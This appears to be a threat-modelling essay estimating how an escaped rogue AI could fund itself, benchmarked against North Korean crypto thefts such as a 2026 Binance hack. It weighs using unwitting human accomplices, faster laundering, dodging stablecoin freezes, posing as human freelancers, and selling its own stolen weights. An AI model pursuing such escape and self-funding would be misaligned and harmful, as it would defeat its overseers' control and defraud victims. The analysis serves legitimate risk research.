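A rogue AI could hire accomplices who knew about the plan, but they would have six months to warn Drift for a reward or demand a bigger share of the money. North Korea runs the same risk, though people may be more afraid to betray it.

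Or the AI could set up a trading firm and hire ordinary salespeople who believed it was legitimate. They would be convincing because they wouldn't be lying, and they couldn't run off with the $1 million if the AI kept the keys. Three salespeople at, say, $10,000 a month each would cost $180,000 over six months, plus travel. After the theft they would tell the police everything they knew, which might include how the firm paid them and where its computers were. The AI would then need a new firm and new staff for the next victim.

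This makes hired people a plausible substitute for a theft of this size, at least for an AI that already has $1 million to deposit. But the method is harder to multiply than the AI itself. A thousand copies can't make a person trust a new business partner a thousand times faster. The copies could cultivate many victims at once, but each theft would require separate salespeople and a separate deposit, and relatively few platforms hold hundreds of millions of dollars.

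### North Korea has AI too

North Korea can use AI labour too, although the comparison so far has assumed that only a rogue AI would have it. North Korea also has safe operators and long-standing brokers. If AI labour leads to more theft, North Korea's total should rise as well, and a rogue AI would compete with it for the same victims.

There is fairly good evidence that North Korean hackers have begun using AI. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes North Koreans using it to get jobs abroad and to improve their hacking. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reports that security experts believe the hackers use it to research targets and deceive people. "I highly suspect that North Koreans used AI to engineer both," Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst now at TRM Labs,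 told Bloomberg, referring to the big thefts of April 2026 from Drift and the KelpDAO platform. Investigators usually infer AI use from an attack's sophistication, so Carlsen's suspicion is weaker evidence than the HexagonalRodent case, in which Hutchins found some of the prompts.

One could argue that the AI still has an advantage because North Korea depends on models that others supply and can withdraw, while a rogue AI could run copies of itself without a supplier. Cursor blocked the HexagonalRodent user it identified, along with the internet addresses involved. Anthropic says it closed several North Korean accounts before they sent any prompts, and OpenAI says its models refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests.

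The reply works only for models that a company keeps on its own servers. North Korea can download others and run them on its own computers. The independent newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 points out in *THE OFFLINE TURN* that a model used this way leaves no record with a supplier and that no one can revoke it. The writer also judges that AI has so far mainly helped North Korea's less skilled workers. If so, its best hackers, who carry out the largest thefts, have gained less.

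A rogue AI's exclusive advantage is therefore the gap between its abilities and those of the best model North Korea can get. That gap may be large at first, especially if the AI has escaped from a leading company. But Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. If such gaps usually close that fast, the AI's advantage would be greatest in the months just after its escape, when it would also have the least money and the fewest chips to run copies on.

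## Would speed let an AI keep more of what it takes?

North Korea lost more than two-fifths of the coins it stole from Binance within hours of the theft, because other companies froze them before the thieves could exchange them. Software acts faster than people, so an AI in the same position might have kept more of the money. The Binance theft is the best case for testing this, since investigators have reconstructed it almost minute by minute.

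### The race on 29 October 2026

An exchange keeps some of its customers' coins offline and the rest in "hot" wallets, which stay connected to the internet so customers can make withdrawals. The Binance thieves took over the system that approves those withdrawals, so they didn't need to steal any keys. They worked on Binance's employees for months, then spent at least 36 hours on final preparations and rehearsed the attack about four hours before it began, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026).

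The thieves took the first coins at 20:05 GMT, and by 20:24 they had drained wallets holding bitcoin, ether, stablecoins and several smaller currencies. TRM Labs counts about $6.36 billion taken on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Elliptic, which counts eleven blockchains, puts the total at $6.43 billion.

Stablecoins made up 54% of the stolen funds, and the thieves had to get rid of them before the issuers noticed. Within about half an hour, they were exchanging the stablecoins for ether and other coins at almost any price.

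An automatic alert reached Chainalysis within the first hour, but an analyst first had to decide whether it showed a theft or Binance moving money between its own wallets, The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports. The researcher Taylor Monahan contacted Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, at 20:38. Tether and Circle, another big issuer, began freezing coins less than half an hour later, according to The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack*. Tether says it acted within 30 minutes of the incident, which fits this account only if the 30 minutes are counted from Monahan's message.

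By then the thieves had exchanged about $786 million, according to Elliptic's figures in Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*. The issuers and one blockchain's emergency committee froze nearly $2.7 billion of what was left.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor two days after the theft, which North Korea denies. Chainalysis considers its strongest evidence to be that it saw coins from Binance mix with coins stolen from another exchange, Bitget, in September (Head Topics' *North Korea Linked to Crypto Theft of About $6.4 Billion, Chainalysis Says*). That evidence depends on the earlier attribution of the Bitget theft to North Korea being correct.

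### Where the rest of the money went

According to TRM's report of 30 October, the attacker held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. That sum and the frozen coins left about $1.26 billion unexplained. TRM's account in Hindustan Times shows that the $2.4 billion covered only bitcoin and about 420,000 ether, which seems to explain most of the gap. CafeF's *Chainalysis* (2026), which included three smaller currencies, put the attacker's holdings at about $3.2 billion by 1 November.

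Figures from several sources allow a rough reconstruction of the missing sum. The values use prices from around the time of the theft.

| Item | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Ether beyond TRM's early count (182,000 coins) | $420 million |
| XRP, the currency of the XRP Ledger | $296 million |
| TRX, the currency of the Tron blockchain | $225 million |
| Coins frozen after TRM's report | $150 million |
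| Losses from hasty trading | $119 million |
| Total | $1.21 billion |

The fit is probably closer than the data justify. The thieves may have bought some of the extra ether with XRP or TRX, in which case the table counts that money twice. The table also omits about 970,000 coins they took on the Solana blockchain. Elliptic's count a week later still left about $470 million unexplained. The Block couldn't tell whether the gap came from falling prices or from the thieves cashing some of it out, though Elliptic thought the amount cashed out was negligible.

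On 12 November the US Justice Department announced that a court had authorised it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Companies had already frozen this money, as part of a $2.7 billion total, to stop it from moving, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026), so the thieves lost nothing further that day. A seizure puts coins under the government's control until a judge decides who owns them.

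The distinction matters to Binance, which had replaced its customers' coins with its own money by 13 November and wants the stolen coins back. But the thief can't spend the coins in either case. By the end of November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen, or 45% of the theft.

### Who can freeze what

Tether, a stablecoin issuer, says it has frozen more than $7 billion of USDT, including the coins it froze after the Binance hack, and returned about $1.2 billion to victims and law enforcement (The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026)). An exchange can freeze any kind of coin, but only after someone deposits it there.

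A few blockchains also have a committee with emergency powers. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that froze 8,426 of the stolen ether, worth around $19 million. Ethereum itself and Bitcoin have no such committee. Authorities can stop coins on those networks only if the thief sends them to an exchange or broker willing to hold them, or if police get the private keys, as the lawyer Patrick Tan explains in Financial Express' *Binance hack*.

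Swap services exchange one cryptocurrency for another without checking identities, and people disagree about whether they can block stolen coins. The FBI urged the operators of one such service, THORChain, to do so. A co-founder had said in October that the service could not block individual wallets, but Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs says such services "are highly centralized" and profit from the thieves' business (Mint's *The shadowy crypto services helping the Binance hackers launder stolen billions*).

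Two days after the theft, a technical fault triggered an emergency pause that stopped most trading on THORChain. The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026) describes how the pause held up the thieves along with everyone else. So it was possible to halt the whole service, even if nobody could block just one customer. By late November more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through THORChain, although some coins may have gone through more than once.

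### Slow thieves who lost almost nothing

Earlier thefts suggest the kind of coin matters more than the thief's speed. The Bybit thieves of February 2025 took mostly ether. They needed ten days to move it through the first stage of laundering and months to cash it out, but lost only 3 to 4% to freezes. The Binance thieves sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of coins within an hour but lost 45%.

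| Theft | Amount taken | Share frozen | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | 3–4% | Ten days for the ether, then months to cash out |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | At most 40% | No full figure is public |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.36 billion | 45% | $786 million of stablecoins within about an hour; most ether and bitcoin still unmoved after 11 days |

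The KelpDAO figure is an upper limit. The thieves moved about $175 million of the loot shortly after Arbitrum intervened, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026), so at most the remaining $117 million could have been frozen by then.

Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern has a clear explanation. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer that can freeze them, so a thief who takes only those doesn't have to exchange them before an issuer acts. An AI that wanted to avoid such freezes could therefore choose targets that hold ether or bitcoin, and so could North Korea. The Binance thieves presumably took the stablecoins because they already controlled the wallets and would gain whatever they managed to exchange in time.

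### What faster selling would have been worth

Speed might let an AI keep a lot more money when it has to race to exchange what it stole. According to Elliptic's figures, the thieves took roughly $3.47 billion in stablecoins and exchanged less than a quarter of it in time.

Their haste also cost them a lot of money. Over nearly 20 minutes, they swapped $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, a loss of 12%. They paid an average of about $2,657 per ether on some exchanges while it cost roughly $2,300 elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders* reports. On Tron, they spent $234 million on TRX in 16 trades, briefly pushing its price on the main trading pool as much as 18% above the wider market. The gap took about ten hours to close.

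These losses come from the limited depth of the market, meaning the amount that people are ready to buy or sell near the current price. A large buyer soon uses up the cheap offers and has to accept worse ones. If a thief sells an amount $x$ and loses a share $s(x)$ to bad prices, the thief keeps

$$x\,(1-s(x))$$

The data firm Bitquery estimates that poor trades cost the thieves $119 million in all. If nearly all of that loss came from the $786 million they exchanged, they lost about 15% of that sum and kept roughly $670 million.

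An AI that had exchanged all $3.47 billion in the same hour would have had to accept worse prices. How much worse is uncertain, since nobody seems to have measured a sale of this size:

- If the percentage loss grows in proportion to the amount, it would reach about 67%, and the AI would keep $1.15 billion.
- If it grows with the square root of the amount, which is a common rule of thumb in ordinary financial markets, the loss would be about 32%, and the AI would keep almost $2.4 billion.

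So perfect speed might have been worth an extra $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion in this one theft. The lower figure may be more realistic, because these markets can be very thin. When the thieves sold $48 million of a smaller stablecoin, RLUSD, its price briefly fell to 81 cents on the dollar.

Even the lower figure is about half of what North Korea stole in the rest of 2026. But the thieves wouldn't have needed an AI to get it. They had known for months that the issuers would respond, and they could have had a program start selling the moment the coins arrived, as they may well do next time.

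### How much is left to automate

North Korea has already automated much of the work that comes after the first rush. In the days after the theft, its software created a new wallet about every 30 seconds and made a transaction every 10 seconds. The pace led some observers to suspect an AI. CoinTurk's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı* explains why Elliptic rejected the idea. When a transaction failed, the software often sent the same one again, whereas an AI agent might have worked out what went wrong and tried something else. Elliptic thinks the pattern fits ordinary scripts that people wrote and supervised. It couldn't tell whether people or some other program chose which services to use.

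An AI's advantage would therefore be mostly in judgement. It could respond to a failed trade or a sudden freeze at any hour without waiting for a human operator. This might save some money, but no one has published an estimate of how much failed transactions cost North Korea. North Korea's hackers could also use an AI agent for this.

Greater speed probably wouldn't have let the thieves steal much more. The hot wallets held only a small part of Binance's assets, and the thieves took less than 4% of what the exchange managed. They also gained from being discovered late, because Binance's systems kept refilling some of the emptied accounts for a while and the thieves kept draining them.

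The preparation is slow because it involves waiting for people, which fast software can't change. A Binance engineer has to agree to a job interview and turn up for it, and Drift's contributors needed six months of meetings before they trusted their supposed partners.

### Coins that can wait

The thieves were in much less of a hurry once they held ether and bitcoin. On 9 November they still hadn't moved the stolen bitcoin or the ether in the nine largest wallets. On 17 November they sent out 74,880 ether, worth about $137 million, over three hours and exchanged it for bitcoin, according to CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026). At that rate the remaining 527,521 ether would have taken about 21 hours, if the market could absorb that much.

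Their waiting suggests they had enough ways to move coins quickly. They still need brokers to turn the bitcoin into ordinary money, and the Bybit thieves spent months on that step. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects the Binance laundering to take months or even years (The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*). An AI that swapped its coins ten times faster but used the same brokers would just spend longer waiting for them.

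Waiting also cost the thieves money. The ether price fell from about $2,300 on the night of the theft to about $1,830 on 17 November. That cut the value of their 602,402 ether by some $285 million, more than twice what they lost through hasty trading. A thief who could sell quickly without moving the price would have avoided this loss, though the price could equally have risen.

North Korea can hold coins through a month of low prices because its keys are safe in Pyongyang and the state has other income. An AI that has to pay for its machines every week may have to sell when prices are low. For ether and bitcoin, North Korea's ability to wait for a better price may be worth more than an AI's speed.

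### Defenders can be fast as well

Most of the delay on the night of the theft came from people confirming what they were seeing. When the thieves were selling fastest, they exchanged about $16 million in stablecoins for ether each minute, so each minute sooner that the issuers acted would have kept roughly that amount from the thieves.

An issuer could automate the first step by having software hold any unusually large transfer out of an exchange's wallets for an hour. However fast the thief was, it couldn't sell the coins during that hour, and analysts would have time to check with the exchange. Legitimate traders would dislike the delay, and there would be false alarms because exchanges move billions between their own wallets, but a temporary hold would do less harm than a mistaken freeze. If issuers adopted something like this, an AI's speed would help it very little with stablecoins,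 and thieves would probably concentrate on coins without an issuer.

For those coins, the defenders depend on the public ledger, which records every transfer, however fast. Within days, Elliptic spotted the thieves trading tokens they had invented, so that their transfers would look like ordinary business. Such tricks leave the record intact, but they take time to unravel, and the thieves can use that time to move the money on (Voice of America's *Elliptic analytics say North Korea launders stolen Binance funds*).

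Investigators can lose track of stolen money even though the record of transactions is complete. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive said that almost 28% of the money had become untraceable, according to MPost's *Bybit Reports Majority Of $1.4B In Stolen Funds Remain Traceable* (2025). Much of the untraceable money had gone through mixing services.

Tracing can be automated, and defenders could use AI for it too, but legal procedures are slower. Thanatus Kangruambutr, a Thai police investigator, complained at a Binance conference in November that by the time his team finished the paperwork, "the money is gone". An AI would gain most from its speed in cases like that, where investigators know where the coins are but need another country's permission to stop them. But North Korea's scripts are already fast enough to move coins before a request that takes weeks is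 approved.

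## Could an AI earn its money by work instead of theft?

North Korea also earns money from computer specialists who work remotely for foreign companies under false names. This income has the advantage that employers rarely try to get the wages back. An AI could try to earn money in the same way.

### What the false employees earn

The latest official figure is nearly $800 million for 2024, from the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026). It matches the top of MSMT's range. A UN panel had earlier estimated that about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 at home earned $250 million to $600 million a year, according to Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*. The FBI says only that there are "thousands" of workers (Volz, *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*).

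The Treasury's figure, like MSMT's upper estimate, looks high for so few workers. But some workers hold several jobs and earn far more than the usual $3,500 to $10,000 a month, a range that 38 North takes from MSMT. *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025) reports that one company unknowingly hired the same North Korean as three different people, using one photograph with three hairstyles.

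The workers keep little of what they earn. MSMT says they normally owe half their income to the organisation that deployed them, and that the government, their superiors and various partners take further cuts. The UN panel found that the highest earners keep 30% and the lowest earners 10% (Gerut).

A worker in China can write code for an Ohio company without help, but he can't collect the company's laptop. The security firm CrowdStrike says American helpers solve "physical, financial, and legal" problems, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). They run the laptop farms and get the worker past the employer's identity checks, and some appear on camera or do the job interview for him.

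Somebody then has to move the wages. The US Treasury says the head of a Vietnamese company converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. A thief who steals cryptocurrency needs the opposite conversion, since wages start as ordinary money. An AI might not have to convert its wages at all if it could pay a cloud company straight from the account that receives them. But the account would be in a helper's name, and the helper could empty it.

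### North Korea already sells AI labour

In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who apparently couldn't write code, fix programs or even communicate professionally without its model Claude (Gerut). Their employers were paying human salaries for work done largely by an AI. This is better evidence than any laboratory test that an AI could earn a salary, provided that the employer thought it was hiring a person. In this case the North Koreans supplied the person and the organisation behind him.

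A rogue AI could assign a copy to every job and never tire, but it would still need a name and an address for each one. Prosecutors said that Christina Chapman's laptop farm in Arizona helped North Koreans get jobs at 311 companies with 68 stolen identities, and that the jobs paid $17.1 million. On average, that is about $55,000 per company and between four and five companies per identity. Chapman received roughly $177,000, or 1% of the total (Gerut).

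She worked with the scheme for about three years, so it brought in perhaps $5.7 million a year. Earning $800 million a year would take about 140 operations of that size, and hers was the largest by revenue that the authorities had broken up by late 2025.

Extra labour would still be worth something. North Korean teams have begun passing work to developers in India and Pakistan, and an investigator at Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, told Gerut that the teams have more work than they can handle. An AI would not be short of labour. It could also afford the human helpers. The same investigator describes offers of $200 a week, or about $10,000 a year, to Americans willing to be the face of a supposed Japanese developer. Some accept within five minutes, and one such identity can hold several jobs.

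The helpers are also how the authorities find the scheme. In September 2026, the month of the Texas raids, CrowdStrike was identifying about two new laptop farms a day (Volz). An AI that ran ten times as many false employees would leave roughly ten times as many laptops in people's homes for investigators to find.

A job can also give a worker the chance to steal. 38 North discusses the 2024 theft of $62.5 million from the online game Munchables, probably by North Korean IT workers. The thieves knew smart contracts well enough to take the coins but then struggled to move them off the original blockchain. An AI with a job at a cryptocurrency company would have the same opportunity and might have the same trouble moving the coins.

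### Working openly as an AI

The AI can earn the salary only by posing as a human. An employer who knew that a model was doing the work could stop paying $55,000 and rent a lawful model instead. An AI that advertised honestly would have to match the lawful model's price, which competition among suppliers pushes towards the cost of computing. The client would also have less reason to trust an anonymous seller with its files than a lawful supplier.

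The market has moved some way in this direction. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed nearly 50,000 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became a better one. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

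A newcomer without a history should find that market easier to enter, but it will have to charge low rates. A 7% fall in demand still leaves most of the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Both companies have an interest in that result, but it is plausible that clients still pay well for someone who can get good work out of a model. A rogue AI might try to offer that service, if clients took it for a person.

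### How often the work is good enough

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can finish real freelance projects. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that professionals had already done for pay, including animations, floor plans, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and was worth $632.60, though the median value was $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

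Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5%, the best when the index first appeared, as a reason to doubt that agents could support themselves. That figure is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rise took less than a year, so these figures may soon be out of date too.

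The index leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the index's tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions. A real client may change the brief halfway through, but may also ask for corrections to work that the index would just count as a failure.

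An AI could do better by accepting only the jobs it is good at. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval (Scale Labs). But clients can easily do many of those jobs themselves with a lawful model.

It would also have to judge the quality of its own work, which models do poorly. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI grade the projects, the grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape.

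### One copy's weekly accounts

Under Qu and colleagues' self-funding condition, expected revenue must at least cover five kinds of cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge M + O + S + F + W$$

Revenue is $R$, and the AI pays $M$ for using the model, $O$ for outside tools, $S$ for servers, $F$ in transaction fees and $W$ for work wasted on failed attempts. Suppose one copy works as well as Fable 5, passes for a human freelancer and attempts one average project a day. If it succeeds 15.8% of the time and earns $632.60 for each success, it brings in about $700 a week.

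The costs depend on whether the copy runs on its own weights or rents a model. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Qu and colleagues report that MiniMax M2.5, a much cheaper model, can run for about $1 an hour. The table uses that figure for a copy with its own weights and Segerie's $1 an hour for a server with one chip. The $50 for tools and fees is a guess.

| Per week | Rents Fable 5 | Runs from its own weights |
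|---|---|---|
| Model use | up to $1,050 | $168 |
| Server | $168 | $168 |
| Tools and transaction fees | $50 | $50 |
| Total cost | up to $1,268 | $386 |
| Expected revenue | $700 | $700 |
| Result | a loss of up to $568 | a surplus of $314 |

Failed attempts need no row of their own, because the copy pays for all seven projects and earns from about one.

An escaped AI therefore has an advantage over an agent that pays retail prices, but not a secure one. If running the model cost $3 an hour, which is quite possible for something as capable as Fable 5, the copy would lose $22 a week. If its projects were worth the median of $200 each, it would earn only $221 and lose $165. In the earlier example of an AI that loses 10% of its copies every week, replacing them cost $300 per copy, which would use up nearly the whole surplus.

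Finding clients may be harder than paying for the chips. This copy needs seven new clients every week and disappoints about six of them. A freelancer with that record would soon have terrible ratings, and a client who rejects the work may refuse to pay or demand a refund. The AI could open new accounts under new names, but that again takes people willing to lend their names. A higher success rate would bring in more money per attempt and let each account last longer.

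### When an AI ran the business

Trials of AI-run businesses have been small. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover the week's cost of running a model at $1 an hour, with about $32 left over. But other agents can publish posts just as cheaply, and they all compete for the same readers.

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. A second round with newer models and better tools mostly stopped the losses, although customers could still manipulate the models.

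Current models would probably do better than either version. But giving in to customers who haggle would matter more for a rogue AI, because it would be dealing with strangers who keep whatever they can get, whereas Anthropic's staff were playing and Anthropic could cover the losses.

### Selling the weights

The file an AI runs from may be its most valuable possession. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, argue this about an imagined artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work. A company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to create it, and a copy called Alice escapes. Alpha has between 100 and a million times Alice's resources, so Alice couldn't catch up soon just by growing a little faster.

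They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The employee has 0.01% as much money as the fund, but if he knows its secret trading strategies, he may hold closer to 10% of its value, because other funds would pay for them. Alice likewise has the weights that made Alpha valuable, and could sell them to a competitor, Beta.

Their estimate of the price multiplies four quantities:

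$$V = K \times m \times h \times s$$

Here $K$ is the cost of training, $m$ is the value of a monopoly as a multiple of that cost (1 to 3), $h$ is the share of profits that survives competition between Alpha and Beta (one half), and $s$ is Beta's share of the market (10% to 50%). With a training cost of $1 trillion, the price is between $50 billion and $750 billion. Xu and Shulman give an upper limit of $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out $h$.

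For a model that cost $1 billion to train (an invented figure), the same assumptions give $50 million to $750 million. Even $50 million is more than North Korea's average theft excluding the five largest, and $750 million is not far below what it stole in 2026 before the Binance theft. If a sale like this were possible, it would be by far the best work available to a rogue AI.

### Who would buy, and what would happen to the seller

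An ordinary company would be buying stolen property, and its customers and the original developer might recognise the model. Xu and Shulman mention legal enforcement and distrust of a rogue AI as handicaps for Beta, but suggest that a buyer in another jurisdiction might have advantages, particularly where export controls keep Alpha's technology out. The most likely buyers are therefore governments hostile to the developer's government, or companies under their protection. Criminals might want the file too, but few could run it, since the very large model in the earlier estimate needed 160 data-centre chips.

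Once a government has the AI's weights, it no longer needs the AI. It also has reasons to get rid of it, since the AI could sell the same weights to a rival. By studying its copy, the government could learn how to recognise other copies and which tricks work on them. The AI could deliver the weights encrypted and have a smart contract release the payment when it disclosed the key. But a contract can't easily check that the decrypted file is a working model, so the government would want to test it before paying, and once it had tested the whole file it might not pay.

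The buyer also has reason to be cautious, because the AI has already escaped from one owner. In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the copy of Alice still at Alpha could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. A copy at Beta could do the same, and Beta would probably pay less for a model it had to retrain or guard closely. The AI might still like the arrangement, because Beta would house a copy and pay for its electricity, which would help the AI survive. But a closely guarded copy could hardly send money to the other copies.

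### The price of a second copy

Xu and Shulman's assumption that competition only halves profits is the weakest part of the estimate. Ben Pace objected in the comments that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until they reach the cost of production. Xu conceded that he didn't know what happens in practice and hadn't found data. He added that, in theory, perfect competition would drive the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, which is very low for software.

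The same problem affects the sale of the weights. Both the AI and the first buyer can resell the file at almost no cost, so the buyer will offer less than exclusive access would be worth. A human inventor could sign an exclusive contract and be sued for breaking it, but nobody can sue an AI, so a buyer has little reason to trust its promise not to sell again.

Free models limit the price even if the AI keeps its promise. The buyer is paying only for the lead over the best model that anyone can download. If the lead is worth $D$ a month and will last $T$ months from the escape, a sale after $t$ months should bring at most

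$$D \times (T - t)$$

If the lead is worth $10 million a month and lasts ten months, the weights are worth up to $100 million on the day of the escape and up to $50 million after five months. After ten months, nobody would pay for them. Ten months is within the range that Cheng and colleagues predicted for others to catch up with Mythos Preview. Before the lead runs out, the AI has to find a buyer, prove what it has and agree on terms without revealing where it is.

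The AI could instead sell services and keep the file. The best prices might come from customers whom lawful suppliers turn away. MSMT reports that since early 2025 a North Korean group has leased ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, from Qilin, a Russia-based gang. North Korean hackers have also tried to sell stolen data to another gang. An AI might rent out its hacking skill in the same market, where it would compete with other gangs and with downloadable models stripped of their safeguards.

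An AI that was good at finding software flaws could also earn money from them lawfully. Many companies pay a "bug bounty" to anyone who reports a flaw in their software, and the AI could collect bounties wherever the company didn't ask for identification. It would compete with researchers who use lawful models to look for the same flaws. GPT-5's search of new smart contracts barely made a profit, even on the assumption that it could take all the money the flaws exposed, and a bounty is normally only a fraction of that amount.

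## How much could an outlaw AI raise in a year?

Bug bounties might pay for a few machines. The largest sums in North Korea's record come from theft, and a short formula connects what a thief takes with what it can spend:

$$U = G \times (1-f) \times (1-c)$$

Gross theft is $G$, of which others freeze or seize a share $f$. The thief then loses a share $c$ of the remainder in conversion, through fees, bad prices and falling markets, which leaves usable proceeds $U$. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of a rogue AI's yearly income, so the results below are rough arithmetic based on published figures and a few assumptions.

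### What Binance's thieves might keep

TRM Labs put the theft at $6.36 billion and the early freezes at nearly $2.7 billion, or 42%. At most $3.66 billion remained. If converting that costs 20%, the thieves end up with about $2.9 billion:

$$(6.36 - 2.70) \times (1 - 0.20) \approx 2.93$$

By the end of November the frozen total had reached $2.85 billion, which would lower the result to $2.8 billion.

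The 20% is an assumption, because nobody outside the trade knows what these brokers charge for sums this large. It isn't wildly pessimistic, since the ether price fell by about that much in the 19 days after the theft, before any broker had taken a fee. The theft itself probably contributed a little to that fall, whereas a theft of $200,000 is too small to move the price. CNA's *Binance freezes assets after US$6.3 billion heist, crypto industry's biggest* reports that bitcoin and ether each dropped more than 3% as markets reacted. A 3% fall takes $72 million off the $2.4 billion of bitcoin and ether in TRM's early count.

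The next table changes one term at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Usable proceeds |
|---|---|
| None | $2.9 billion |
| Only 4% frozen, as in the Bybit theft | $4.9 billion |
| 70% frozen | $1.5 billion |
| Conversion costs 5% | $3.5 billion |
| Conversion costs 50% | $1.8 billion |
| Half as much stolen | $1.5 billion |

Each extra percentage point of the stolen funds that is frozen costs the thieves about $51 million, compared with $37 million for each extra point of conversion cost. The best case in the table yields three times as much as the worst, even though the amount stolen differs by at most a factor of two.

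The formula also assumes that the thief can convert everything within the year, which for Binance looks doubtful. If the available brokers can handle only an amount $B$ in a year, the first year's proceeds are

$$U = \min\{G(1-f),\ B\} \times (1-c)$$

The Bybit thieves had roughly $1.4 billion left after freezes and needed months to cash it out. That suggests $B$ is at least about $1 billion for North Korea. If it were $1.5 billion, the Binance thieves could spend $1.2 billion in the first year and still hold more than $2 billion in coins at the end. A new AI with few brokers would have a smaller $B$ and might reach that limit with a much smaller theft.

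### One theft is half the record

Without Binance, North Korea's total since 2017 is about $6.4 billion, or about $0.65 billion a year. Including the Binance money, which was taken in about 20 minutes in October 2026, doubles the yearly average to $1.3 billion.

If ordinary thefts lose the same share to freezes and conversion as the Binance theft in the first calculation, each stolen dollar yields 46 cents, and $650 million becomes $300 million. That may overstate the losses. If 4% were frozen, as in the Bybit theft, the same thefts would yield $500 million. In a plausible ordinary year, North Korea would therefore get $300 million to $500 million in usable proceeds, roughly a tenth to a sixth of what the Binance theft might yield.

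The right baseline for an AI depends partly on how long it survives. Suppose a very capable thief has a one in ten chance each year of carrying out a theft like the Binance one. North Korea can keep trying for decades, but an AI that survives for two years has only a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, so an ordinary year is the right baseline for most such AIs.

Even North Korea's ordinary year would be hard for a newcomer to match. TRM Labs finds that North Korea accounted for 85% of the value stolen in crypto hacks in 2026, up from 7% in 2020. The worldwide total to late October was therefore about $8.7 billion, of which all other thieves took about $1.3 billion. An AI only as good as the best of those other thieves would presumably have taken a small part of that $1.3 billion.

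There are plenty of coins to steal. Binance alone held about $162.8 billion for its customers, according to its 2025 annual report (CNA). A much better hacker could steal more of this than the Binance thieves did, so past thefts don't set a firm upper limit on $G$.

### Does 5% of email fraud bring in hundreds of millions?

In METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered a different crime, business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a manager and gets a company to send a payment to the wrong account. They estimated that rogue AIs would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that market.

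The latest American figures give a lower estimate. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, records $3.05 billion in losses from email payment fraud, and 5% of that is $152 million. Earlier years give a slightly lower figure still. Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) puts average losses over the three years to 2024 at about $2.8 billion a year, and 5% of that is roughly $140 million.

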